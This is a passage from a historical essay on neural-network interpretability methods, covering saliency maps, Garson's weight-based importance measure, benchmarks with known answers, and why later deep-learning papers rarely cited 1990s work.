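
The gradient includes B, which was reducing the higher unit's activation, and leaves out C, which the image did not activate. The projection leaves out B and includes C. Zeiler and Fergus describe the projection as showing the pattern that originally caused the activation, but it can contain the pattern for C, which played no part.

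They set negative values to zero because the activities they were reconstructing are never negative. As a result, the projection does not depend on which units were on. It depends on the particular image only through the recorded pooling positions and the strength of the initial signal. In a network without pooling, every image would give the same projection except for its brightness, but the gradient would still differ because different images activate different units. Simonyan and colleagues also point out that the gradient works for any layer, including the final class scores, whereas the projection was designed for convolutional layers.

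### Watching units respond

Yosinski and colleagues' program showed several of these views on one screen. It arranged the fifth layer's 256 feature maps, each 13 by 13 values, in a grid and updated them as the user moved in front of a webcam. When the user selected a map, the program showed beside it the nine training images that activated it most strongly, their projections, and images produced by activation maximization. The user could cover an object or bring in another and see at once which units reacted.

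The nine images that activated one feature map most strongly were all of dog faces, and their projections contained nothing else. The map also responded to flowers on a blanket in a test photograph. The optimised images gave some sign of this, but anyone who looked only at the top nine would have labelled the map a dog detector. A list of the strongest inputs leaves out inputs that activate a unit less strongly, which may include most of those it responds to.

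The webcam also showed that the network's class probabilities could be unstable. When the camera showed a person but none of the 1,000 classes the network had been trained on, camera noise alone made the probabilities jump about. The last three layers were all unstable in this way, while many detectors in the fifth layer stayed steady.

### Does a single unit mean anything?

Early researchers disagreed about whether individual units were worth studying. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, wrote that NETtalk's knowledge of pronunciation was "shared among many processing units". Rosenberg studied the structure of those shared patterns in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987). Some researchers doubted that anyone could interpret a trained network at all. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes Robinson's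 1992 remark that we may have to accept "the inexplicable nature of mature networks".

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a unit stands for a single thing with whether a single thing has its own unit. In the family-tree network, each person was represented by a pattern across six units, yet several of those units had identifiable meanings, such as nationality or generation. Bullinaria's finding that large networks hardly depend on any one unit is evidence about whether they spread information over many units, but it does not show that each unit is meaningless.

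By 2015 the evidence on whether single units had distinct meanings was mixed. Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find units in the fourth and fifth layers that seemed to detect text, flowers, fruit or faces, although the training labels had no class for faces or text. But Szegedy and his co-authors had reported in 2013, in their paper on adversarial examples, that the images that most activated a random combination of units had as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. They compared the images by eye, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, their result means that a coherent set of nine images is not enough to show that the network uses a unit as a detector.

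Many researchers later came to think that single units typically mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in October 2026 in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. This estimate allows a neuron to have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so the figure would presumably be lower if each neuron had to have a single job overall.

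Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2026, in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1", that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron could still have different meanings on different inputs, like the feature map that responded to both dogs and flowers.

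## Testing importance scores against known answers

Researchers can't easily confirm that a unit detects dogs, because nobody knows in advance what a trained network has learned. They can test importance scores for a network's inputs by generating data from a formula, training a network on it, and checking whether the scores rank the inputs correctly. Ecologists and hydrologists were doing this by the early 2000s, well before anyone tested saliency maps of photographs.

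### Garson's measure

Much of the early argument concerned a measure that Garson published in 1991 in the magazine *AI Expert*. It uses only a network's weights. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, explain it for a network with one hidden layer:

1. For each input and hidden unit, multiply the weight into the unit by the weight from the unit to the output, and ignore the sign.
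2. Divide each product by the sum of the products for that hidden unit, which gives every input a share of the unit.
3. Add up each input's shares over all the hidden units, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.

In symbols, if wⱼᵢ is the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j*, vⱼ the weight from there to the output and *H* the number of hidden units, the importance of input *i* is

Iᵢ = (1/H) · Σⱼ ( |wⱼᵢvⱼ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖvⱼ| )

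Kingston and colleagues object to the absolute values. An input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The two effects then cancel, at least partly, but Garson's measure adds them. The alternative, which Olden and Jackson used in 2002, keeps the signs and adds up the products:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢvⱼ

A network with two hidden units shows what each formula misses:

y = tanh(2x₁ + x₂) − tanh(2x₁ − x₂)

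| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's share | 67% | 33% |
| Sum of signed products | 0 | 2 |
| Derivative at (0, 1) | 0 | 0.84 |
| Derivative at (1, 1) | −0.82 | 0.43 |
| Change in *y* at (1, 1) when the input is set to zero | +1.29 | −0.23 |

Garson's measure gives x₁ twice the importance of x₂, although x₁ has no effect on the output when x₂ is zero. The signed sum gives x₁ no importance, which is also wrong, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1 lowers *y* from 1.52 to 0.23. x₁ controls how strongly x₂ affects the output, and a single number per input can't express that.

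Another oddity is that the outgoing weight vⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels, and a hidden unit that hardly affects the output counts as much as any other. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting radon levels* (2021) prints the formula in the same form. A chemistry paper, *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents* (2025), uses a version that also goes by Garson's name but multiplies each share by the outgoing weight. Suppose hidden unit A has incoming weights of 9 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 10, while unit B has incoming weights of 1 and 9 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. The first version scores the two inputs equally, and the second gives them 89% and 11%.

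### What "important" means

From 1995, Warren Sarle of the statistical software company SAS maintained the list of frequently asked questions for the Usenet group on neural networks. One question was how to measure the importance of inputs. Sarle considered the answer too long for the list, so he put it on a separate page. The list entry also links to a bibliography of the research, with the advice "don't believe everything you read in those papers".

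SAS staff kept referring people to that page. When a user called rboire tried to work out variables' importance from a network's weights, Wendy Czika of SAS replied that the company generally advises against it because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

Such a case is easy to construct by adding a hidden unit to any trained network. The unit's input is 100 + 10x₃, where x₃ lies between −1 and 1, so the unit is always saturated and outputs practically 1. It connects to the network's output with a weight of 1, and a constant of −1 there cancels its contribution. The network computes the same function as before, but the new unit adds 10 to the signed sum for x₃ and gives x₃ a large share by Garson's measure, even if the original network made no use of x₃.

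Derivatives and removal do not have this problem, because they depend on the function the network computes and not on how the weights implement it. A derivative, or the change in output when an input is removed, measures the input's influence on the network, while the change in error measures how useful the input is for prediction. If a network has fitted noise in an irrelevant input, that input influences the output, but removing it would improve predictions on new data.

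Correlated inputs are a problem for all of these measures. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the right answer is their common value. The networks y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = 5x₁ − 4x₂ then make identical, perfect predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer one of them. Their derivatives, however, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). Each set of derivatives describes its own network correctly, but a scientist can't use it to determine which variable matters in nature, because it depends on which network the training happened to produce.

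### Sixteen methods on seven data sets

In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, a paper for the ESANN conference in 2000, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa compared 16 ways of ranking inputs. They used seven classification problems, including heart disease, credit approval and the voting records of politicians, and added a useless random input to each. Because the scores depend on a network's random initial weights, they trained ten networks for every problem and averaged each method's scores over them. They then removed inputs in order, starting with the lowest ranked, and trained at least ten new networks on each remaining subset. They judged each method by the accuracy of its best subset, and ties went to the smaller subset.

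The paper repeats the overall ranking from its authors' 1999 comparison of the same methods. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers, with the number of inputs in brackets.

| Method | Basis of the score | Place, 1999 | Heart disease | Voting | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utans | Replacement by a fixed value | 1 | 76 (5) | 96 (5) | 98.9 (11) |
| Tetko | Size of the weights | 2 | 81.3 (10) | 95.9 (12) | 99.1 (9) |
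| El-Deredy | Derivatives | 5–7 | 82.9 (5) | 95.4 (6) | 98.9 (10) |
| Cloete | Derivatives | 8 | 80 (6) | 94.7 (10) | 99.6 (12) |
| Lee | Replacement by a fixed value | 16 | 76.9 (11) | 92.1 (11) | 98.4 (21) |

The method of Utans and Moody, which replaces an input with its mean, ranked first overall, but on heart disease it was seven points behind El-Deredy's derivatives with the same number of inputs. The method that ranked last also replaces inputs with a fixed value, so the general idea behind a method doesn't predict how well it works.

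The paper set out to test whether weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, improves the rankings. Across all methods and problems, it improved them in 43 cases, worsened them in 43 and made no difference in 24. With weight decay, four of the five derivative methods gave identical results on all seven problems, probably because small weights keep the hidden units in the nearly straight part of their curves. The derivatives are then almost the same at every point, so how they are averaged makes little difference.

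The comparison is careful, but it tests whether a ranking helps to choose inputs for a new network. Different subsets of inputs can support equally good predictions, so a high score doesn't prove that the ranking describes the network it came from. The random input could have been a small test with a known answer, but the paper doesn't report where each method ranked it.

### Trout nests and simulated data

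Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods in *Ecological Modelling* in 2003, using a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from features of the river. They judged partial derivatives the most useful because these gave the most complete results, followed by varying one input over its range while holding the others fixed. They found that Garson's measure ranked the inputs well but was unstable. They ranked stepwise methods, which add or drop one input at a time, last.

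A year later, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) objected in the same journal that nobody knows the true importance of each variable for trout, so the earlier comparison could not show which method was right. For *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, they generated data with relationships they had chosen, trained networks on many samples and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. The signed sum of products did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's measure, the one ecologists used most, came last.

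The early comparisons disagree about which method is best, partly because they used different standards. Replacing inputs with their mean did best in 1999, judged by the accuracy of new networks. Derivatives did best in 2003, judged by the completeness of the results, and signed weights did best in 2004, judged by agreement with a known ranking. *Determining the saliency of input variables in neural network classifiers*, a simulation study from 1997, had also found that a measure based on connection weights worked quite well.

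Only comparison with a known ranking tests whether an importance score is correct, and the result still depends on the simulated data. Olden and colleagues defined importance by the strength of each variable's correlation with the outcome, which is a linear relationship. A network can learn such a relationship with its hidden units mostly in the nearly straight part of their curves, where the signed sum is nearly proportional to the derivative. Their study is therefore strong evidence against Garson's measure, which failed on an easy problem, but weaker evidence for the signed sum on problems where hidden units saturate or inputs interact.

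### A good prediction with the wrong weights

Kingston and colleagues tested the signed sum on a time series generated by

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

Their network received the previous 15 values, of which only three mattered. To decide which inputs to keep, they adapted a procedure from Olden and Jackson. They shuffled the target values to remove any real relationship with the inputs, retrained the network many times, and kept an input only if its signed sum was larger than in 95% of the shuffled runs. After several rounds, only the three correct inputs remained. No hidden units remained, which was also correct because the formula is linear.

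They also compared the final network with one from an early round, which still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units.

| Input | True weight | Signed sum, 3 inputs | Signed sum, 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ₋₁ | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| xₜ₋₄ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| xₜ₋₉ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| xₜ₋₁₂ | 0 | – | 3.498 |
| xₜ₋₁₃ | 0 | – | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

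The larger network had a slightly lower error, although its largest sums belonged to two irrelevant inputs. Kingston and colleagues conclude that it had learned the wrong relationship and that prediction error alone can't reveal this. But they also report that the two networks' outputs almost coincided when plotted, which would be hard to explain if the larger one really depended so strongly on xₜ₋₁₂ and xₜ₋₁₃. The weights from those inputs may instead lead into a hidden unit that is usually saturated, like the one added to the network above. In that case the signed sum is at least partly at fault, and a derivative would have exposed the problem.

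Even a correct importance score is of little use to a scientist if the network is poor. In *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan describe one of their own ecological models, scored on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.746 on its training data, 0.663 after a statistical correction for overfitting, and 0.511 on independent data. Because the network did barely better than chance on independent data, a ranking of its inputs would reveal very little about the habitat.

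### Retraining after removal

Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, reviewed more than 60 papers on choosing inputs with neural networks. Many of the papers did not compare their results with those of the full set of inputs. In those that did, the networks with fewer inputs were usually no better, and significant improvements were rare. If a network has learned to rely on irrelevant inputs, scores computed from it will reflect that, and Romero and Sopena thought this might explain the poor results.

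Their remedy was to remove an input, retrain the network without it, and only then measure the error, because a retrained network may use other inputs to make up for the loss. This takes much more computation: eliminating 20 inputs one by one requires about 210 trained networks, compared with about 20 without retraining. In their experiments on artificial and standard data sets, the improvement was significant enough to justify the extra computation. They knew of only seven earlier methods that retrained in this way. Mørch and colleagues had already used retraining to define the saliency of a voxel in 1995, and *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons* (1998) proved that its measures give a lower limit on the accuracy of a classifier rebuilt without the feature.

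Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim applied the idea to saliency maps in 2018, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and trained a new network on the result. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. For plain gradients and integrated gradients, it fell no faster than when they replaced pixels at random. Some methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image did better. Even with 90% of the pixels replaced at random, a network could still classify more than 60% of ImageNet images correctly, so much of the information in the photographs was redundant.

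Retraining is better suited to choosing inputs than to explaining an existing network. Photographs are redundant, so a correct map can still score badly. For example, the original network may have used a dog's face, while the retrained one recognises the dog by its legs once the face is removed. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer, because removing exactly the object leaves its outline behind.

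### Shifted inputs and randomised weights

Kindermans and colleagues tested a simpler requirement in 2017, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate, so that the network gave the same outputs and worked in the same way as before. The explanations should also have stayed the same, but those produced by several methods changed.

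For the network y = 2x at x = 3, the output is 6, the gradient is 2 and gradient times input is 6. If 10 is added to the input and the network is adjusted to compensate, it becomes y = 2x − 20 at x = 13. The output and gradient are unchanged, but gradient times input is now 26. Integrated gradients gives the same score in both cases if the baseline is shifted with the data, but not if it stays fixed. This problem can occur without a deep network, and it also underlies Moody's 1994 argument against replacing an input by zero.

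In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which combines the blocking rules of the gradient and of Zeiler and Fergus's projection, stayed much the same until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. These maps still showed the object's outlines, much as a simple edge detector would, although the network could no longer classify anything.

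Adebayo and colleagues also tested the method by training networks on images with shuffled labels and comparing their maps with those of properly trained networks. Olden and Jackson had trained networks on shuffled targets in 2002, but they used the results as a baseline for judging individual inputs and assumed that the importance measure itself was sound.

None of the three later papers appears to cite the comparisons by Gevrey, Olden or Fernández-Redondo. They showed again that methods disagree, that a plausible result proves little and that testing a method requires a case with a known answer. The failure of guided backpropagation could not have come from the early work. That method's rules were designed for many layers of rectified linear units, and its maps were convincing because people can recognise an object in a picture, which they cannot do with a list of ten scores for river features.

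The weakness of the old weight-based measures in deep networks was also discovered later. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) discusses these measures and points out that researchers developed them for networks with a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the unit is inactive.

### Old measures and new benchmarks

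Researchers still judge importance scores by whether they look right. In *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis*, Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues applied several methods to a network trained on diabetes data. SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs, ranked blood pressure, age and two blood measurements highest. It did not rank body mass index among the most important variables, although the medical literature had led the researchers to expect it there. Shuffling the values of one input at a time gave a ranking that changed from run to run. SHAP and sensitivity analysis agreed only that blood sugar mattered least and the patient's sex second least. The researchers preferred sensitivity analysis because its results fitted the medical literature best, the kind of standard Olden and colleagues had rejected in 2004. Simulated data would have been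 a better test, and others in the same tradition had used it, as in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance in artificial neural networks* (2007).

Garson's measure is also still in use. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) applies it to a network that estimates the concentrations of two similar chemicals from two electric currents. For the first chemical, the measure ranks that chemical's own current higher, as expected. But in the first three hidden units that the paper lists, the products for this current are all positive and those for the other current are all negative. The network apparently subtracts the second chemical's interference. This is more informative than the ranking, but Garson's measure discards the signs that show this.

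Researchers who study language models have returned to testing methods against known answers. In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues published MIB, a benchmark that includes a model trained to carry out a computation chosen in advance, so that they know which internal connections matter. Attribution patching did well among the methods for finding such connections, especially when it averaged gradients along a path, as integrated gradients do. The same year, Heap and colleagues applied the idea of the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Features from a transformer with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those from a trained one.

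## What the later papers cited, and what missing citations can show

It is hard to establish whether the later researchers knew the early work, but their citations are the easiest evidence to check. Six well-known papers from 2009 to 2015 list 176 references in total. Six of those references are early-period works on analysing neural networks, if one counts two comparisons from 2003 and 2004. All six are in two papers that Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote.

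### Six reference lists

The four papers are Erhan and colleagues' on activation maximization, Zeiler and Fergus's on occlusion, Simonyan and colleagues' on saliency maps, and Yosinski and colleagues' on clearer optimised images. Müller worked with Baehrens and colleagues on gradient explanations and later with Bach and colleagues on layer-wise relevance propagation.

The last column of the table gives the earliest work on analysing neural networks that each group cites. It excludes citations for data, training methods and network designs. Two works in that column have not come up before. Hinton and co-workers generated pictures of a chosen digit in 2006 by fixing a network's label units, and Setiono and Liu extracted readable rules from trained networks in 1995. Bishop's entry is an earlier textbook, *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*.

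| Paper | Works cited | Median year | Oldest work and its subject | Earliest work on analysing a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, 2009 | 18 | 2008 | 1996, natural images | Hinton and co-workers, 2006 |
| Baehrens and colleagues, 2009 | 39 | 2005 | 1936, iris flowers | Bishop, 1995 |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | 23 | 2010 | 1989, convolutional networks | Erhan and colleagues, 2009 |
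| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | 13 | 2010 | 1998, convolutional networks | Erhan and colleagues, 2009 |
| Yosinski and colleagues, 2015 | 23 | 2013 | 2003, statistics of photographs | Erhan and colleagues, 2009 |
| Bach and colleagues, 2015 | 60 | 2010 | 1986, backpropagation | Setiono and Liu, 1995 |

For three of the six groups, the earliest work cited on looking inside a neural network is a technical report from 2009. None of the six cites Zurada on sensitivity analysis, Mørch on saliency maps, Mozer and Smolensky on relevance, or Williams, Linden and Kindermann on inversion.

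The year of the oldest paper in a reference list is a poor guide to how far back the authors looked for similar methods. Baehrens and his co-authors cite Fisher's 1936 paper because they used its flower measurements, and Erhan and his co-authors cite a 1996 paper for its image patches. Zeiler and Fergus cite LeCun's 1989 work for the design of their network, but nothing from the fifteen years after it.

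The six early-period entries are in the reference lists of two papers. Baehrens and his co-authors cite Bishop's textbook and the 1998 chapter *Efficient BackProp* for input pruning, and they also cite Féraud and Clérot's 2002 paper. Bach and colleagues cite Setiono and Liu, as well as comparisons of importance measures by Gevrey and by Olden, which they present as work in ecological modelling. A reader who looked up those two comparisons would have found partial derivatives, Garson's measure and most other 1990s methods.

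Müller's two papers also have the longest reference lists, so it is unclear whether they cite the earlier work because he knew the field or because they had more room. Simonyan and his co-authors wrote a short workshop paper. In the paper by Erhan and his three co-authors, a third of the cited works are by at least one of them.

### What the authors claimed as new

Erhan and his co-authors compared three ways of displaying what a unit responds to. They described two of them, activation maximization and sampling, as new to the best of their knowledge. They credited the third, which combines the weights of lower layers, to a paper that Honglak Lee and co-workers had published a year earlier on the same kind of network. So they had thought about predecessors, and the one they named was recent.

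Erhan and his co-authors also compared their approach to the way neuroscientists study single neurons, which points to another line of earlier work. In 2006, Berkes and Wiskott published an algorithm in *Neural Computation* for finding the stimulus that most excites a model neuron whose response is a quadratic function of its input. They held the energy of the stimulus constant, the same constraint as the fixed input length in the 2009 report. Erhan and his co-authors do not cite them. Zeiler and Fergus do, but only for a way of exploring inputs close to the best stimulus. By 2017, Montavon and colleagues listed Berkes and Wiskott alongside the 2009 report as a source for activation maximization. That citation traced the method back another three years, to computational neuroscience, but not to the inversion papers of the 1980s.

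Simonyan and his co-authors claimed less than their later reputation suggests. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to apply Erhan's method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They also acknowledged that their saliency map resembled an earlier technique by Baehrens and his co-authors, though they described that technique as used "in the context of Bayesian classification" when it works for any classifier. Zeiler and Fergus called their projection novel but did not say the same of occlusion.

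Authors' clearest acknowledgement of a predecessor they had left out concerns a much more recent paper than the 1990s work. Bach and colleagues presented layer-wise relevance propagation as a novel concept in 2015. In 2017 three of them, Montavon, Samek and Müller, wrote that Landecker and colleagues had proposed the propagation approach in 2013 to explain hierarchical networks. The 2015 paper's 60 references do not include Landecker's paper, although it was only two years old, used current vocabulary and had "Interpreting Individual Classifications" in its title. A relevant paper can therefore go uncited without a long interval, a change in vocabulary or the loss of a generation of researchers.

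### Explanations for the gap

Changed vocabulary probably did matter for activation maximization, since a search under that name would not have led to papers on inversion. In November 2014, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, reconstructed photographs from a network's internal activity. It cited Williams, Linden and Kindermann, and Lu and his co-authors, and acknowledged that these researchers had used similar algorithms, though without a preference for natural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi's use of the older term may partly explain why they found this work, but their aim was also closer to inversion, because they wanted to match a whole vector of activities and not just raise one.

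Differences in vocabulary explain the other cases less well. Zeiler and Fergus used the old term "sensitivity analysis" for occlusion. Baehrens and his co-authors also compared their gradients to sensitivity analysis and discussed its use in expert systems and in detecting statistical outliers, but did not mention the neural network research of the same name. The term "saliency map", used in 2013, was already in the title of the 1995 paper, *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, although a search for it would also have returned many papers on visual attention.

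Poor access may have kept later researchers from finding particular early papers, but it can't have hidden all the early work on any one of these methods. Some sources were difficult to obtain, such as Klimasauskas's magazine article and the proceedings in which Williams described inversion. But IEEE's online library held the 1989 conference paper by Linden and Kindermann and the 1995 one by Mørch and colleagues. The 1999 survey of inversion by Jensen, Reed and colleagues appeared in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, ten months after the LeCun article that Simonyan and his co-authors cite from the same journal. Baehrens and his co-authors were even able to cite Suermondt's 1992 dissertation.

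Missing citations are easier to explain when the researchers were new to neural networks. In 2012 the Oxford group of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman entered the ImageNet localisation contest with part-based models and Fisher vectors, which are not neural networks, and a year later they were analysing a deep network. People who change methods that quickly have little time to read the new field's old conference papers. Yosinski and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that their software would especially help the "vast numbers of newcomers to deep learning". But being new to the field doesn't explain the omissions in the 2009 report, because Yoshua Bengio, one of its four authors, had worked on neural networks since before 1990. It doesn't explain the omissions in Müller's papers either.

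The idea that authors overlooked earlier work because its aims differed from theirs best fits the reference list of Baehrens and his co-authors. They cite Suermondt and Féraud, who wanted to explain individual conclusions or small groups of cases, but not Ruck and Zurada, who wanted to discard inputs. Authors look for work that shares their purpose, and they would not expect a paper with a title about selecting features to contain a method of explanation. But this idea does not fit every case. Mørch and colleagues, like the researchers of 2013, wanted to understand a trained network. A difference in purpose also made a citation less likely without ruling it out, since Rasmussen and his co-authors cited Zurada in 2012 although they wanted brain maps and not shorter lists of inputs.

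The last explanation is that the method is so close to backpropagation that anyone might find it. Several people had found inversion independently by 1989, as Linden remarked on Usenet. The history of pruning supports this explanation. Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula isn't one that people find by accident, and the researchers who revived it in 2017 cited the original. But Molchanov and his co-authors proposed the much simpler product of activity and gradient without citing Mozer and Smolensky. Simplicity can't be the whole difference, though. LeCun, who co-wrote Optimal Brain Damage, remained one of the best-known people in the field, which must have helped researchers remember the second-order methods.

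### What the lists cannot settle

An author may know a work well and still not cite it. In their 2012 paper with Rasmussen, Hansen and Strother did not cite the 1995 paper that introduced their own saliency map. Simonyan and his co-authors did not cite it either, but that does not prove they had never seen it.

Reference lists are weak evidence of when an author learned of earlier work. Vedaldi, for example, co-wrote both the 2013 paper, which cites no work on inversion, and the 2014 paper, which cites several. He may have learned of the inversion literature in the eleven months between them, or he may have already known it and thought it irrelevant to saliency maps.

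Researchers can also learn a method without reading the original paper. Bishop's 1995 textbook derives the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and both of Müller's groups cite it. Someone who learned the calculation from the textbook, a lecture or a colleague's program would have drawn on the early period without being able to name Ruck or Zurada. Conversely, a citation does not prove influence. Bach and colleagues may have found the two ecological comparisons after working out their own method, or a reviewer may have suggested them.

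Independent reinvention means arriving at a published method without drawing on the publication. A reference list can make this plausible, but establishing it requires letters, drafts or the authors' testimony. The closest thing to testimony in these six papers is the claim of novelty by Erhan and his co-authors. If that claim was sincere, none of the four connected their method with network inversion when they wrote the report.

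Later papers often cited a paper that cited the early work. Simonyan et al. cite Baehrens et al., who cite Féraud and Clérot. Yosinski et al. cite Mahendran and Vedaldi, who cite Williams's 1986 paper. However, Yosinski et al. mention Mahendran and Vedaldi for their use of natural-image priors, and start their own account of optimised images with Erhan's report. Citing the latest paper in a line of work is normal practice, but it makes the line look shorter with each new paper.

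### How surveys and histories remember the early work

Montavon, Samek and Müller partly restored the connection in 2017. They describe sensitivity analysis as a regular tool in scientific applications, with examples from cancer diagnosis (2001), ecology (2003) and the prediction of mutations. They add that researchers had more recently used it on deep image classifiers, and cite the 2013 saliency map, which they thus present as a late example of an older kind of method. But only three of the 56 works they cite date from before 2003, and Zurada's and Ruck's papers are not among them.

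*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) also describes saliency maps as a common method based on sensitivity analysis. It traces ablation, the removal of components to see what they do, to neuroscience studies of brain damage. That is correct, but the paper omits the psychologists who had lesioned artificial neural networks around 1990.

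In 2019 Hansen, Vedaldi and Müller, who came from three different lines of this history, edited *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* with Samek and Montavon. Hansen and Laura Rieger contributed a chapter, *Interpretability in Intelligent Systems: A New Concept?*, in which they urged researchers to learn from more than fifty years of work on explanation. Their examples were expert systems and the methods that brain-imaging researchers had developed to measure the uncertainty of their maps.

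Other overviews start later. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject as a response to the success of deep networks. It compares itself with six previous surveys, all from 2016 or later, although Steppe and Bauer had surveyed measures of feature saliency in 1997. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a teaching page, opens with the "earthquake" of 2012 and presents occlusion as work that soon followed. Bau calls Zeiler and Fergus's results very surprising, because it had been far from clear that a dog classifier would depend on a small part of the picture.

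A student who learned the subject from the teaching page would have no reason to look for older work, though such a page doesn't have to give a complete history, and occlusion maps of photographs were new in 2013. The researchers who did recall the early work had often taken part in it, as Hansen and Müller had, so its continued presence in the literature has depended on a few people with long careers.

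### Merton on multiple discovery and on uncredited ideas

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal case, and that a discovery made by only one person is what needs explaining. Merton and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them by two parties and 51 by three. Merton reasoned that once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people work on a problem, someone will solve it. The input gradient fits this account well, since backpropagation supplied the necessary knowledge in 1986 and researchers in several places soon applied it to inputs. It is less clear why anyone would discover the same thing again in 2009. Merton's account allows for such a long delay only if news of the first discovery failed to arrive, and the missing citations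 don't explain why it would have failed. The theory is also hard to refute. Nobody appears to have reinvented Optimal Brain Surgeon, but that doesn't count against the theory, because researchers never forgot the method and so had no need to reinvent it.

Merton also described how a field stops citing its most successful ideas, which he called "obliteration by incorporation" in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source, and eventually without knowing the source. Five of the six groups, all but Baehrens's, analysed neural networks and used backpropagation or a close relative of it, but only Bach and colleagues cite the 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The missing citation in the other four reference lists does not show that those groups hadn't heard of backpropagation. Zeiler and Fergus likewise call it common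 practice to visualise a network's features, mostly those of its first layer, and give no reference. The same has since happened to work from the later period. Bau describes the plain gradient map as "maybe too simple to be credited to any specific researcher", and so credits neither Simonyan nor Ruck and Klimasauskas.

Incorporation can explain why nobody cites a source for the derivative. It does not explain the missing citations for activation maximization, which was presented as new, because researchers do not present common knowledge as new. It also does not explain the missing citations for the early warning that a gradient vanishes when a unit is saturated, or for the early finding that importance measures disagree. If the field had absorbed these lessons, researchers would not have had to demonstrate them again.

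### Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan on loss and continuity

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a field which changes its framework can lose results as well as gain them. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, could explain why metals resemble one another by saying that all metals contained it. Lavoisier's chemistry explained far more, but for a long time it could not explain this resemblance. Something similar happened to global rankings, which order inputs by how much they matter over the whole data set. Such a ranking makes sense for inputs like income or river depth, but hardly for pixels, since the pixel in row 40 and column 112 shows a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Researchers who moved from tables to photographs had good reason to stop asking which input matters most overall, and they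 also stopped using the methods for answering that question.

Kuhn's remarks on textbooks fit the rest of the gap better than his idea of loss does. He observed that each generation's textbooks are rewritten around the current framework, which makes the past look like either a preparation for it or nothing at all. An introduction that begins in 2012 treats the methods of the 1990s this way. The gap is not a loss in Kuhn's sense, because researchers in 2013 trained their larger networks with the same algorithm as in the 1990s and described them with the same mathematics, so anyone could have understood Zurada's formula as written.

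Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan offer ways to decide whether two bodies of work belong together without counting citations. In a 1970 essay on the methodology of scientific research programmes, Lakatos treated a series of theories as one programme if they share a hard core of assumptions and a plan for which problems to take up next. Supporters protect the core by adjusting their other assumptions. Laudan objected in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that even core assumptions change. He held that a research tradition remains the same tradition if each stage keeps most of the assumptions and methods of the stage before.

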